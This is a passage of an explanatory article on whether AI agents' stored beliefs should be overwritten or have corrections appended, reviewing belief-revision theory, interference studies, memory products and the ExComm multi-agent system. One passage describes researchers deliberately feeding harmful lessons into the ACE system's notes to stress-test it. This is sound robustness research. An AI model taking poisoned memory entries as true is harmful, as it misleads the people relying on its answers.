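# Overwriting or Appending Corrections to an AI Model's Stored Beliefs When the Corrector May Be Wrong

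## What it means to correct a stored belief

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Its *belief state* is the written record of what it currently takes to be true, which it reads before each step. Each entry is a *claim*, such as a value, a date or an intermediate result. Some claims are wrong, and users, tools and other models send the agent corrections. The system can overwrite the old claim with the corrected one, or keep the old claim and add the correction next to it. The choice is hard because the source of the correction can also be wrong.

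### Belief states and correctors

An AI model's beliefs can be stored in several forms. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, trained pairs of small models to play text adventure games. One model keeps a list of plain-language claims, each with a word for how certain it is (for example, that a key is "probably still in the living room"), and the other chooses the next move. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a probability for a yes-or-no event, summaries of the evidence on each side and a list of open questions. Beliefs can also be stored in ordinary text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude models a directory of such files and an instruction to view it before doing anything else.

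An agent's later steps depend on these notes because it often has little else to go on. In the system that Singh and colleagues built, the model that picks the move receives only the goal, the current claims and the latest observation, not the full history of the game. If the notes give the wrong location for the exit, the agent goes to the wrong room. Agents that keep their whole history can also carry errors forward. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) calls this pattern "history error accumulation" and describes an agent that leaves a filter out of a database query, gets a wrong table, and reuses it in later steps as if it were correct, so that the final output is internally consistent but wrong.

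Agents seldom recover from their mistakes unaided. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake. Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs after that mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong than if it was right. Some of that ratio probably reflects hard tasks, where an agent would make repeated mistakes anyway, and the study covered all kinds of mistakes, not only false entries in notes. Still, the recovery rate is low enough to explain why designers look for outside corrections.

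A *corrector* is whatever supplies a correction. It may be a user who objects to a remembered preference, a tool that returns a conflicting value, a second model that checks the first, or another agent working on the same problem. Some correctors deserve more trust than others. Singh and colleagues treat a direct observation of the game as final and instruct their model to immediately replace any claim it contradicts. Checking models have a more mixed record. According to the description reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), an agent built on Google's Gemini to play the video game Pokémon Blue had a second instance of Gemini review its context every 25 turns, criticise its play and try to point out hallucinations. Google's report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists that second instance among the causes of the agent's fixations on things that were not true. One fixation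 concerned a tea for a thirsty guard, an item that exists only in remakes of the game. Once false information entered the agent's goals and summaries, it could take a very long time to undo.

Researchers can correct a model through its written notes or by altering its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it answers a given question differently. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) doubted that altering the weights amounts to rational belief revision. A typical edit consists of a prompt and a desired completion ("The Space Needle is in", "London"), with no source or evidence to help the model judge how far to believe it. If a language model simulates many different authors and has no settled views of its own, it is also unclear whose belief the edit changes. And nothing in a model's training teaches it to revise related beliefs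 after a few steps of further training on one sentence. They tested this on an 83-million-parameter model trained from scratch on facts about a partly artificial world. The edited model always gave the new fact when prompted for it. But when the new fact should have changed the answer to a related question, the model was right only 1% of the time. For example, changing where a person was educated could change their most likely occupation. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The choice between overwriting and appending, however, applies to written notes, where an entry can name its source and the agent can read an old claim alongside a new one.

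### Hard and soft updates

A *hard update* replaces the old claim with the corrected value. A *soft update* keeps the old claim and adds the correction beside it as a suggestion that may be wrong. Both terms and the example that follows come from *ExComm* (2026), a system in which a checking model settles disagreements between agents working in parallel.

Two agents need the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8. The candidates are the two-digit multiples of 24, namely 24, 48, 72 and 96. Agent A has written down 96, which is correct. Agent B stopped searching too soon and has written down 72. A checker finds that their notes conflict and sends a ruling to both agents. It returns 96 if it tests both numbers and takes the larger, but 72 if it stops after confirming that 72 is divisible by 6 and 8.

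| Ruling | Update | Agent A's notes (before: 96) | Agent B's notes (before: 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96, right | Hard | The number is 96. | The number is 96. |
| 96, right | Soft | The number is 96. A checker suggests 96; this may be wrong. | The number is 72. A checker suggests 96; this may be wrong. |
| 72, wrong | Hard | The number is 72. | The number is 72. |
| 72, wrong | Soft | The number is 96. A checker suggests 72; this may be wrong. | The number is 72. A checker suggests 72; this may be wrong. |

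When the checker is right, both agents continue from 96 after the hard update, and nothing in Agent B's notes can lead it back to 72. The soft update leaves Agent B with both numbers and doesn't settle which to use, so Agent B may work the problem out again, accept the checker's answer, or continue with 72.

When the checker is wrong, the hard update erases the only correct answer that either agent had. It also hides the error, because the two agents now agree and a second comparison of their notes would find no conflict. Under the soft update, Agent A still has 96, and the conflict with the suggestion gives it a reason to check. The soft update doesn't help Agent B, which already had 72 and now has a checker's backing for it. So a soft update protects only agents whose claim was right to begin with.

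Neither kind of update changes conclusions that an agent has already drawn. If Agent B had added up the digits of its original number, its notes would still contain the sum 9 after a hard update to 96, when the right sum is 15. Whether it can fix this depends on what else it wrote down. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) gave models notes on a purchase of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, with a planted mistake (the pens come to $27) and the wrong total that follows from it, $55. Kwon then sent a correction that named the mistake without supplying the answer. If the notes had kept the total and dropped the prices, the models could not work out the correct total of $46, and four of the eight models tested tended to repeat a stale value when they would have declined to answer with an empty memory. The correction worked when notes of the same length kept the prices instead. This matters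 especially for soft updates, because a retained claim is useful only to an agent that can check it. Agent A can always recompute 96 from the question, but it could not recompute a figure copied from a web page that it can no longer consult.

### Three choices inside the two labels

The terms "hard" and "soft" each cover three decisions that a designer could make separately: whether to delete the old claim, whether to word the correction as a verdict or a suggestion, and whether to send it to one agent or all agents.

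A system can choose between conflicting claims without deleting the one it rejects. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, describes a memory in which the claim that Alice takes penicillin meets a later claim that she takes amoxicillin. The system picks one, stores it in a current row of its database and moves the other to an audit row that ordinary reads skip. An agent that looks up Alice's medication finds a single drug, just as it would after a hard update, but the rejected claim remains recoverable. Overwritten claims can also survive unintentionally. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* produces a new belief state at every step, but the system appends each version to a message history that the model reads in full, so the model still sees the superseded versions.

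The wording of a correction can also vary, whether or not the old claim is deleted. Agent B's notes might read "72; this is wrong, the number is 96", which keeps the old claim but marks it as wrong. They might instead read "96, according to a checker that may be wrong", which deletes the old claim and hedges the new one. When a new memory contradicts an old one, the system in *Memanto* (2026) lets the agent replace the old memory, retain it, or take no side by keeping both and flagging the conflict for human review. A trial that switches from "replace" to "append as a suggestion" changes both deletion and wording, so a difference in its results cannot by itself show which change caused it.

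*ExComm* limits a correction's reach by sending a ruling only to the agents whose claims clashed, so a third agent with no view about the number would receive nothing. With *shared state*, meaning notes or memory that several agents read and write, one edit changes what every agent reads next. Some designs limit who may make the edit. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes one, Memory-R1, in which a single manager agent does all the adding, rewriting and deleting. A mistake by the manager still reaches every agent that reads the memory. In the example with the wrong ruling, all the damage came from the ruling's reach, because a hard update to 72 sent to Agent B alone would have changed nothing, and Agent A would have kept 96.

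The two methods also differ in when someone has to choose between the old claim and the new one. Anthropic's memory tool has a `str_replace` command, which in the documentation's example changes "Favorite color: blue" to "Favorite color: green", and an `insert` command, which adds a line without changing the rest of the file. Whoever replaces the line makes the decision once, at the time of the edit. A soft update with `insert` leaves both colours in the file, so the model has to choose between them each time it reads the file and needs to know. It may have more or less evidence than the writer had, and it may not make the same choice each time.

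### A mistake in the notes or a change in the world

When a correction replaces blue with green, blue may have been wrong from the start, or the user may have liked blue before and now prefer green. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, used *revision* for taking in new information about a static world and *update* for bringing a record up to date when the world changes, as when a database must reflect a 5% increase in Joe's salary. They argued that no single set of rules suits both. Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, make the same distinction. Changing 72 to 96 is a revision in this sense, because the answer was always 96. The terms "hard update" and "soft update" use "update" more loosely to cover both cases.

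Whether a fact changed or was recorded wrongly affects what should happen to everything else in the notes. If Joe's salary rose in June, the old figure is still true of May, and a calculation of May's tax still stands. If someone entered the salary wrongly, every calculation that used it is suspect. Overwriting handles a real change well enough when only the present matters, but it loses the history. Appending the new salary as a suggestion that may be wrong is misleading, because both figures are right for their own months and only need dates. Under Wang's definition, two claims about the same thing contradict each other only if the periods for which they hold overlap. A record of penicillin until 15 April and one of amoxicillin from that day on would not conflict.

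To apply such a test, a system must record both when a fact was true and when it stored the fact, and plain notes often lack the first of these. In *Memanto*'s example of a conflict, a project deadline of April 15 is followed by one of May 1. The deadline could have been postponed, or the first date could have been a mistake, and the two entries don't show which. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, add the case in which both claims are true in different contexts, such as a user who wants brief answers at work and long ones at home. They warn against handling all of these cases by always keeping the newest value. That rule, *last-write-wins*, is nonetheless the simplest form of hard update, and it requires no judgement about who is right.

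## The case for overwriting the old claim

Defenders of overwriting argue that an agent has to act on one account of the facts, so it should resolve a conflict when it finds one. They can cite a 1980s theory of rational belief change and recent experiments in which language models gave outdated answers because the old values were still in their context.

### The AGM theory of belief revision

AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, describes how an ideally rational agent changes its beliefs. In the notation of *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), K is the set of sentences the agent believes, together with everything that follows from them. *Expansion*, K + α, adds a sentence α without checking whether it is consistent with K. *Contraction*, K − α, gives up α and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. *Revision*, K * α, adds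 α and keeps the beliefs consistent.

The *success postulate* fixes what happens to new information:

α ∈ K * α

In words, the new sentence is always among the revised beliefs. The *Levi identity*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, splits revision into two steps:

K * α = (K − ¬α) + α

The agent first gives up whatever implies the opposite of α (written ¬α), then adds α. Suppose its notes contain three sentences:

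1. Ana works in the Paris office.
2. Everyone in the Paris office speaks French.
3. The audit is in June.

Someone then tells the agent that Ana does not speak French. No single entry contradicts this, but the first two together imply that she does, so the agent must give up at least one of them. The postulates don't determine which one, so the theory also needs a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief, called *epistemic entrenchment*. If sentence 1 came from the staff directory and sentence 2 from a colleague's passing remark, the agent would drop sentence 2 and add the new sentence. It would then believe that Ana works in Paris, that the audit is in June and that Ana does not speak French.

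If the agent had used expansion, it would have kept all three sentences and added the fourth. Its beliefs would then contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. A soft update avoids this by recording only that someone suggested the new claim. But the agent still has to decide whether Ana speaks French before it can choose what language to email her in, for example.

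The AGM theory of belief revision supports replacing only what conflicts with a correction, because it aims for minimal change. Under its inclusion postulate, K * α ⊆ K + α, revising the beliefs K to accept α may add nothing beyond what K and α jointly imply. Under the vacuity postulate, as *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) formulates it, an agent whose beliefs don't contradict the new sentence keeps all of them. The theory therefore gives no support to a model that regenerates its whole notes file each time something changes.

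Language models follow only part of this. *AGM-Bench* tested seven models against the postulates on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information arrived. All seven usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they systematically changed more than necessary and disturbed unrelated beliefs. When several revisions came in a row, the models kept withdrawn information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over repeated ones.

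These models are older, and the problems were synthetic. Still, if a model tends to hold on to withdrawn information, that is a reason to delete the information from its notes rather than rely on the model to disregard it. The tendency to drop unaffected beliefs is a reason to have ordinary software change the single entry, since a model that rewrites the file may lose other entries.

### How outdated values interfere with current ones

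When a model's notes hold several values for the same item, the model has to work out which is current and can get it wrong. Overwriting prevents this mistake by leaving only the current value. Psychologists call the human version of this problem *proactive interference*, in which things learned earlier get in the way of recalling things learned later.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a psychological test of how old information interferes with recall of newer information. The language model reads a mixed stream of updates to as many as 46 items, such as "visual art: Braque", then "tools: plunger", then "visual art: Pollock". It must then give the latest value of each item. As updates per item increased from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so the first few extra updates did the most harm. Many models reached zero accuracy.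 When interference was low, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the correct one. As interference rose, they came from further back, and at the highest levels models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

A longer stream is also a longer text, which could by itself explain the decline. Wang and Sun therefore kept the text the same length and varied how many of the 46 items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two items and right less than 5% of the time with all 46. They also tried telling models to forget the earlier values of an item. At 100 updates this gained less than 10 percentage points, and errors began to cluster around the place where the instruction appeared. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant gave made-up ones, as though one task had ended and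 another had begun. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45. The instruction's small effect matters more for memory design, because marking an old claim "outdated, ignore" is a similar request.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, asking for either the first or the latest value of an item. As the number of values per item rose from three to 300, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3%, while accuracy on the first value fell only to about 25%. Earlier values of the same item made up 56.1% of the errors on the latest value. Across the study, the models gave over 97% of their wrong answers without any sign of doubt.

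However, models differed a great deal. On a score that combines accuracy across all levels of interference (maximum about 188), Claude 4.5 Opus got 170 for recalling the latest value, GPT-5 got 99 and o1 got 22. *Learning to Forget* (2026) traces interference to the transformer architecture behind these models, in which every earlier entry takes part in each attention computation and nothing selectively excludes the superseded ones. The Claude result suggests that a model can nonetheless learn to give such entries little weight. Both interference studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Few notes files contain 300 values for one item, and with three values the average model was right 94% of the time.

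*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a test closer to real agent memory, found large effects with far fewer old values. It stored statements about facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for, and then asked 468 questions about the current facts. Of the 468 facts, 423 had only two versions. For each question, the memory passed its five best matches to a model. Murshed compared two memories that always put the same current statement first. One overwrote older versions as new ones came in, while the other kept them, so the older versions usually appeared further down its list.

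| Model answering | Old versions overwritten | Old versions kept, no dates | Old versions kept, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Since the top result was identical for every question, the gaps between the first two columns must come from the other statements in the list. This is the best direct evidence for overwriting, and a strong argument against keeping old values without dates. The model had no reliable way to tell which undated statement was current, because the memory listed the newest first and a reader could just as easily assume the newest was last. In the last column, where each statement showed its year, nearly all of overwriting's advantage disappeared. (Overwriting scored 97.2% with GLM-4.6 when its statements showed years too.) The experiment is therefore only a weak argument against keeping old values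 that are dated.

The facts in Murshed's test had also changed in the world, and the test left out corrections that say an earlier statement was wrong. For those corrections, a date shows which claim came later but not which is right. Old claims can also do harm in another way, because a model may resist a correction while it can still see its own earlier answer.

### Deciding when the new information arrives

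Overwriting forces a system to decide which claim to keep when it writes the correction. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when systems put that decision off. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without saying so. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg months later. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

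The new information was usually available when the answer was wrong. LightMem, the strongest existing memory system tested, retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old situation still held, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, but the answer was still wrong in 99.0% of those cases. Earlier, when the new remark came in, LightMem had found the old memory among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

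Chao and colleagues then built a system, CUPMem, that uses a model to reassess each affected memory as soon as new information arrives. The model can keep the memory, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. With the same model, GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. The researchers designed both the test and the system, which may inflate the gain, but the gain is large. The result supports resolving conflicts early more than deleting old memories, because CUPMem keeps stale memories as history and only stops the model from treating them as current.

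### What memory products do

Commercial memory systems have tried both approaches. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) calls the stage at which a system merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards information of little use *memory evolution*. Mem0, a widely used memory service, originally had a language model handle this stage by choosing one of four operations, which *Choosing How to Remember* (2026) lists as ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP (do nothing). According to an online explainer titled *Mem0*, the system looked up the ten most similar memories for each new fact, then added the fact if nothing matched, merged it into a memory that it extended, or deleted a memory that it contradicted.

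In April 2026, Mem0 removed the UPDATE and DELETE operations from its memory algorithm. It explained in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) that overwrites sometimes erased important details and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new version stores both cities, so an agent can still work out what "your old neighborhood" refers to. Mem0's score on LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations, rose from 67.8 to 94.4, and its score on the test's questions about updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6. But the same release also changed the search method and began storing facts stated by the agent, so the gains can't be attributed to ending overwrites. On BEAM, a harder test with million-token histories, the new system's weakest category was resolving contradictions, at 35.7.

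Other designs fall between deleting an old claim and leaving it in place. Graphiti keeps a superseded claim but marks it as invalid from a certain time. LangMem, a library from the company LangChain, updates memories in place. ERASE, a research method, finds the five stored facts closest to each new one and asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. Murshed ran all of these on 150 facts and had Qwen2.5 14B answer from what they returned.

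| Memory | What happens to the old claim | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple store | Kept | 57.3% |
| Mem0, older release | A model may update or delete it | 72.0% |
| Mem0, newer release | Kept | 62.7% |
| Graphiti, as installed | Marked invalid, but search ignores the mark | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid claims first | Marked invalid and ranked lower | 89.3% |
| LangMem, Qwen2.5 deciding | Updated in place | 83.3% |
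| ERASE, GLM-4.6 deciding | Rewritten or deleted | 98.0% |
| Ideal overwriting | Replaced, with every match known | 100.0% |

The two Graphiti rows show that marking a claim invalid helps only if the search then excludes it. Graphiti had correctly invalidated most of the outdated claims, but its default search still returned them. When the search used the marks, the results came much closer to those of overwriting, and no history was lost. The comparison between the two Mem0 releases is less clear. The older release did better here, but the newer one led by 58.0% to 50.0% when later statements used only a short form of a name.

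That reversal points to a practical difficulty with overwriting, because a system must first recognise that two statements are about the same thing. When every statement repeated the full name, an overwriting memory that matched exact names returned the current value first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the figure dropped to 16.9% because the memory could no longer match them to the entry that needed replacing. Adding a table of known short forms raised it to 77.6%. Overwriting also depends on news arriving in order. When Murshed shuffled the order, the exact-name memory's score fell to 47.2%, about the same as that of a memory that never deletes anything.

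The results also depend on the model. When the smaller Qwen2.5 made the decisions in ERASE, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement had not mentioned, and for 13.3% of the facts no version remained in the results. This resembles the unnecessary retractions in *AGM-Bench*, except that a deletion from memory is permanent. In LangMem the larger model, GLM-4.6, did worse. It tended to combine old and new values into a chronology, and correct answers fell to 61.3%.

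### Claims that rested on the old one

A conclusion drawn from a wrong entry outlasts the entry, as the digit sum of 9 did in the earlier example. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose notes record that the user is free on Friday afternoon and that a 3pm review meeting is therefore feasible. The assistant plans to book the meeting, but the user then mentions a flight that afternoon. If the system overwrites only the contradicted entry about the user's availability, the entry about the meeting remains, and the assistant books it.

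The AGM postulates don't settle whether an agent should drop a belief that has lost its support but doesn't clash with the new one. They require the agent to give up beliefs that do clash, and minimal change favours keeping the rest. *Truth maintenance* systems, from an older line of work in artificial intelligence, record which beliefs support which and withdraw those left unsupported. But they must be given these links of support, and an agent's notes rarely state them.

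Wang and colleagues built StateGraph, a system that tries to recover the links between claims. It first collects pairs of claims that might be connected, for instance because they concern the same event or because one was an input to a tool call that produced the other. A model then judges whether the second claim in each pair would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the second claim would fail, and weak if the first contributes to the second but isn't essential to it. If the second would be unaffected, the two claims are only about similar things, and the system discards the link.

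When a claim is overturned, StateGraph traces the claims that depend on it. If a dependent claim has no other support, StateGraph withdraws it when the dependence is strict and flags it as uncertain when the dependence is weak. In the example, it would withdraw the claim that the meeting is feasible and return the booking for replanning. If a colleague had meanwhile agreed to run the meeting in the user's place, the meeting would still be feasible and the claim would stay. Without this check, correcting an error would also delete work that is still sound.

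The researchers tested the system on 50 cases they wrote, scoring how accurately each method identified the affected claims, with both missed claims and false alarms counted as errors. StateGraph beat their reimplementation of CUPMem by 6.9 percentage points when the affected claim was one step from the change, and by 26.0 points when it was three or more steps away. The test was small and run by the system's designers, who call the results initial evidence. StateGraph also used more tokens and time than ordinary memory search, at about 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case against 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds, though CUPMem used over 90,000 tokens.

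StateGraph strengthens one part of the case for overwriting and weakens another. A firm decision that the old claim is wrong gives a system a clear signal to withdraw what followed from it, while a suggestion placed beside the claim does not. But StateGraph also requires a record of the old claim and what rested on it, which is lost when one line simply replaces another in a text file. It therefore changes the claim's status and preserves the earlier version with its provenance (the record of where it came from).

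### Whether the correction deserves acceptance

The main objection to overwriting is that the success postulate assumes a trustworthy source. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as a way to change beliefs minimally "when definitive information arrives". A ruling from a checking model is often not definitive. In the earlier example with two agents, the success postulate would require Agent A to give up 96 for the checker's wrong answer of 72. The postulate also applies regardless of who supplied the new sentence. If a careful user says 96 and an unreliable checker then says 72, the agent ends up with 72 because that answer came last.

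A defender of AGM can answer that the theory covers how to accept new information, and that an agent should decide beforehand whether to accept it. If Agent A trusts the checker, it revises its beliefs with the sentence "the number is 72". If it doesn't, it can revise them with "the checker says the number is 72", which is true even if the checker is wrong and doesn't contradict the claim that the number is 96. Both revisions satisfy the success postulate. The first amounts to a hard update and the second is close to a soft one. This answers the objection, but it also means that AGM can't be used to choose between the two kinds of update, because the choice depends on how far the agent should trust the corrector.

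The experiments, too, show what an agent gains from no longer seeing a wrong old claim but don't measure what it loses when the old claim was right and the correction was wrong. In the two interference studies and in *StaleBench*, the latest value was the right answer by design, except in the runs where Murshed scrambled dates or arrival order. Similar conditions in ordinary memory tests help explain why last-write-wins does about as well on them as subtler methods.

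Moving the old claim to an audit row, as in the medication example, reduces that loss only if someone other than the agent notices the mistake, because the agent reads only the new value.

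## The case for appending the correction as a suggestion

Defenders of soft updates make three arguments. If the correction is wrong, the agent still has its original claim and can return to it. A visible contradiction between the claim and the correction gives the agent a reason to check which is right. And when several agents work on the same problem, appending corrections preserves each agent's reasoning, so the agents stay different enough to catch each other's later errors. *ExComm* makes all three arguments and compares appending with overwriting in an experiment.

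### How ExComm checks and corrects agents

*ExComm* usually runs four agents on the same problem and takes the majority answer. Each agent has a document of beliefs, a to-do list and tools such as a code interpreter. At each step it picks a task from the list, carries it out and updates its beliefs with what it learned. The system then does the following:

1. A checking model collects the beliefs of all the agents.
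2. It extracts conflicts, meaning sets of claims that can't all be true, and records which agent made which claim. It can also flag an error in a single agent's notes.
3. It investigates each conflict with tools of its own, while the agents take no part.
4. It writes a ruling that gives the correct claim and explains how it verified it, and sends this only to the agents involved in the conflict.
5. Each of those agents adds the ruling to its beliefs as a soft update.

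Another module compares the agents' to-do lists. If two agents are taking much the same approach, it instructs one of them to try something else, and that agent must comply. On one problem from AIME 2025, a US school mathematics competition, the agents were all using coordinate geometry. The module instructed one of them to reason without coordinates, and only that agent solved the problem.

The method can work only if an agent's errors tend to conflict with other agents' claims. To measure how often they do, the designers ran four copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which did not communicate, on AIME problems and on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that require tools such as web search. Three critic models with access to the reference solutions then looked for factual errors and checked whether, by the step where each error occurred, any other agent had made a different claim about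 the same thing.

| What the other agents had written | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| At least one had made a different claim | 71.5% | 67.0% |
| None had mentioned the matter | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| All had made the same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |

About 70% of errors therefore produced a conflict that a checker could detect. A checker would fix fewer than that, because it might miss the conflict or resolve it wrongly, and the other agent's claim might also be wrong. The figures also come from agents that had not yet influenced one another. Once agents share the checker's rulings, their later errors could conflict less often.

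Across two years of AIME and the three difficulty levels of GAIA, the full *ExComm* system averaged 46.2% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, against 40.5% for the best alternative. With the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, it averaged 62.3% against 57.3%. Extra computation could explain part of this gain, but four agents under *ExComm* also cost less to run than eight independent ones and did slightly better, scoring 66.5% against 66.0% on AIME and 32.6% against 30.6% on GAIA.

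### The effect of soft updates alone

To measure what each part contributed, the designers added the parts one at a time and tested each version with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on AIME 2024 and on GAIA's hardest level, Level 3. Error recovery is the share of an agent's factual errors that it corrected before giving its final answer, as judged by the critic models.

| Version | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, GAIA Level 3 | Error recovery, AIME 2024 | Error recovery, GAIA Level 3 |
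|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 65.3% | 9.0% | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| Checker added, without soft updates | 68.3% | 8.0% | 33.5% | 12.0% |
| Rulings appended as suggestions | 71.4% | 9.3% | 33.6% | 13.3% |
| Enforced diversity added | 72.5% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 25.6% |

Soft updates raised accuracy by 3.1 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points on GAIA Level 3. On GAIA, using the checker without soft updates was slightly worse than using no checker, which is what one would expect if the checker's wrong rulings were erasing right answers.

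However, these differences amount to very few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems (*MAS-OPD*, 2026). *ExComm* doesn't state how many Level 3 questions it used. The whole GAIA benchmark has 75 Level 3 questions (*GAIA*, 2023), but researchers normally use a smaller validation set, which has 26 (*Agent KB*, 2025), because the answers to the rest are not public. *ExComm* probably used those 26, since its critics needed reference solutions.

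| Change | Problems gained, AIME 2024 (of 30) | Questions gained, GAIA Level 3 (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the checker without soft updates | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Appending rulings as suggestions | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Enforcing diversity | +0.3 | +1.4 |

The fractions arise because each score is an average over three runs. On AIME 2024, three runs give 90 answers, and soft updates got about three more of them right. The ablation has no error bars. If the runs were independent, each score could have a standard error of up to 4.8 points, and the difference between two scores could have a standard error of up to 6.8. The real figures are probably lower, because agents solve some problems every time and fail others every time, but a gain of 3.1 points could still be luck. On GAIA, 1.3 points would be a single question even if the designers used all 75 questions.

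The recovery figures give soft updates even less support. If seeing a contradiction leads agents to recheck their claims, they should correct more of their errors, but on AIME 2024 the recovery rate rose only from 33.5% to 33.6%. Soft updates might have helped by preventing new errors, since a wrong ruling that overwrites a right claim creates an error. The recovery rate is a share of the errors made, so it wouldn't show whether agents made fewer of them. *ExComm* doesn't report how many errors the agents made under each kind of update, or how often the checker was wrong. If the checker was nearly always right, soft updates had few wrong rulings to protect against, and the accuracy gain needs another explanation.

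Enforced diversity raised recovery by far the most, from 33.6% to 50.6% on AIME 2024 and from 13.3% to 25.6% on GAIA Level 3. This supports the idea that agents correct more errors when they work differently. But here the agents worked differently because they were instructed to change plans, and no version combined those instructions with overwriting. So soft updates might add nothing to the full system, or they might add more than they did without enforced diversity.

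*ExComm* also did not measure whether overwriting makes agents more alike. It scored diversity by how little the agents' texts overlapped, and compared the full system only with two other ways of sharing information. The full system scored 60.5. Multi-Agent Debate, in which agents read and respond to each other's progress, scored 53.0. Mixture-of-Agents, which merges the agents' work after each step and has them all continue from the merged version, scored 4.2. Replacing everything an agent has written with a shared version clearly destroys diversity, but overwriting one claim changes far less.

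And as noted earlier, such a comparison can't separate the effect of keeping the old claim from the effect of hedging the new one.

### When the correction is wrong

*ExComm* describes one case in which a soft update seems to have saved the answer. On a GAIA question, the checker confused its units and issued a wrong correction to a valid calculation. The agents still had their own derivations alongside the correction, and in later steps they recognised the checker's mistake and answered correctly. *ExComm* concludes that soft updates are necessary when a checker can be wrong.

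One case can't establish that. The designers chose it as an illustration and didn't rerun it with overwriting, and an agent that had lost its old figure might still have noticed the unit mistake when it used the new one. The case is more useful for showing that the agents had kept the working behind the figure. Kwon's models also needed the working behind a total to correct it.

The designers also describe a case in which the checker was right. An agent had modelled a set of points as a circle when they formed an astroid, a star-shaped curve with four tips. The agent accepted the appended ruling and switched to the right curve, so an agent can still take good advice under a soft update. The designers concede that repeated wrong rulings could still mislead agents, but they did not plant any to see how often this happens.

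In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) tested 140 cases in which a memory held an object's location and then received a false report that the object had moved. A later message said that the new location was wrong but did not repeat the old one. When their memory kept the old location and a record of what had replaced it, it restored the right answer every time. When it deleted old values, it never did, and could not have, because the old location was no longer stored. Graphiti also never recovered the old location, although it had kept it, because it has no operation for making an invalidated claim valid again. A plain store that kept every message and left the model to interpret them recovered the location 97.9% of the time when the retraction came straight after the false report, and 92.0% when 32 unrelated messages came between them.

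This is good evidence for keeping old claims, but Qin and Lu's memory normally presents the new value as current and keeps the old one in the background, so it does not make soft updates. Hu and colleagues describe a wider shift in agent memory from hard replacement to "soft, time-aware updating". There too, "soft" refers to how a system retires an old entry, not to doubt about the new one. In Qin and Lu's test, someone also told the agent that the update was false, whereas a soft update is supposed to help the agent find that out for itself.

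*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called ACE, which has to work with bad additions to its notes without any such warning. ACE keeps its notes as a list of short items, such as strategies and common mistakes. One model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the result, and a third turns these lessons into new items. Each item has counters for how often it helped or misled the first model. The researchers used ACE to label terms in financial documents and had the second model supply harmful lessons at regular intervals.

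| Harmful lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.3% |
| Every 10th step | 77.0% |
| Every 5th step | 76.1% |
| Every step | 66.7% |
| (No notes at all) | 70.7% |

The notes remained useful until every step brought harmful advice. But the test didn't include notes that overwrite old items, so it can't show that appending protected the system. The analogy with factual corrections is also loose. Several good lessons can outweigh a bad one about the same kind of task, but the agent's original claim may be the only entry that contradicts a wrong ruling about a number.

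### Noticing and settling a contradiction

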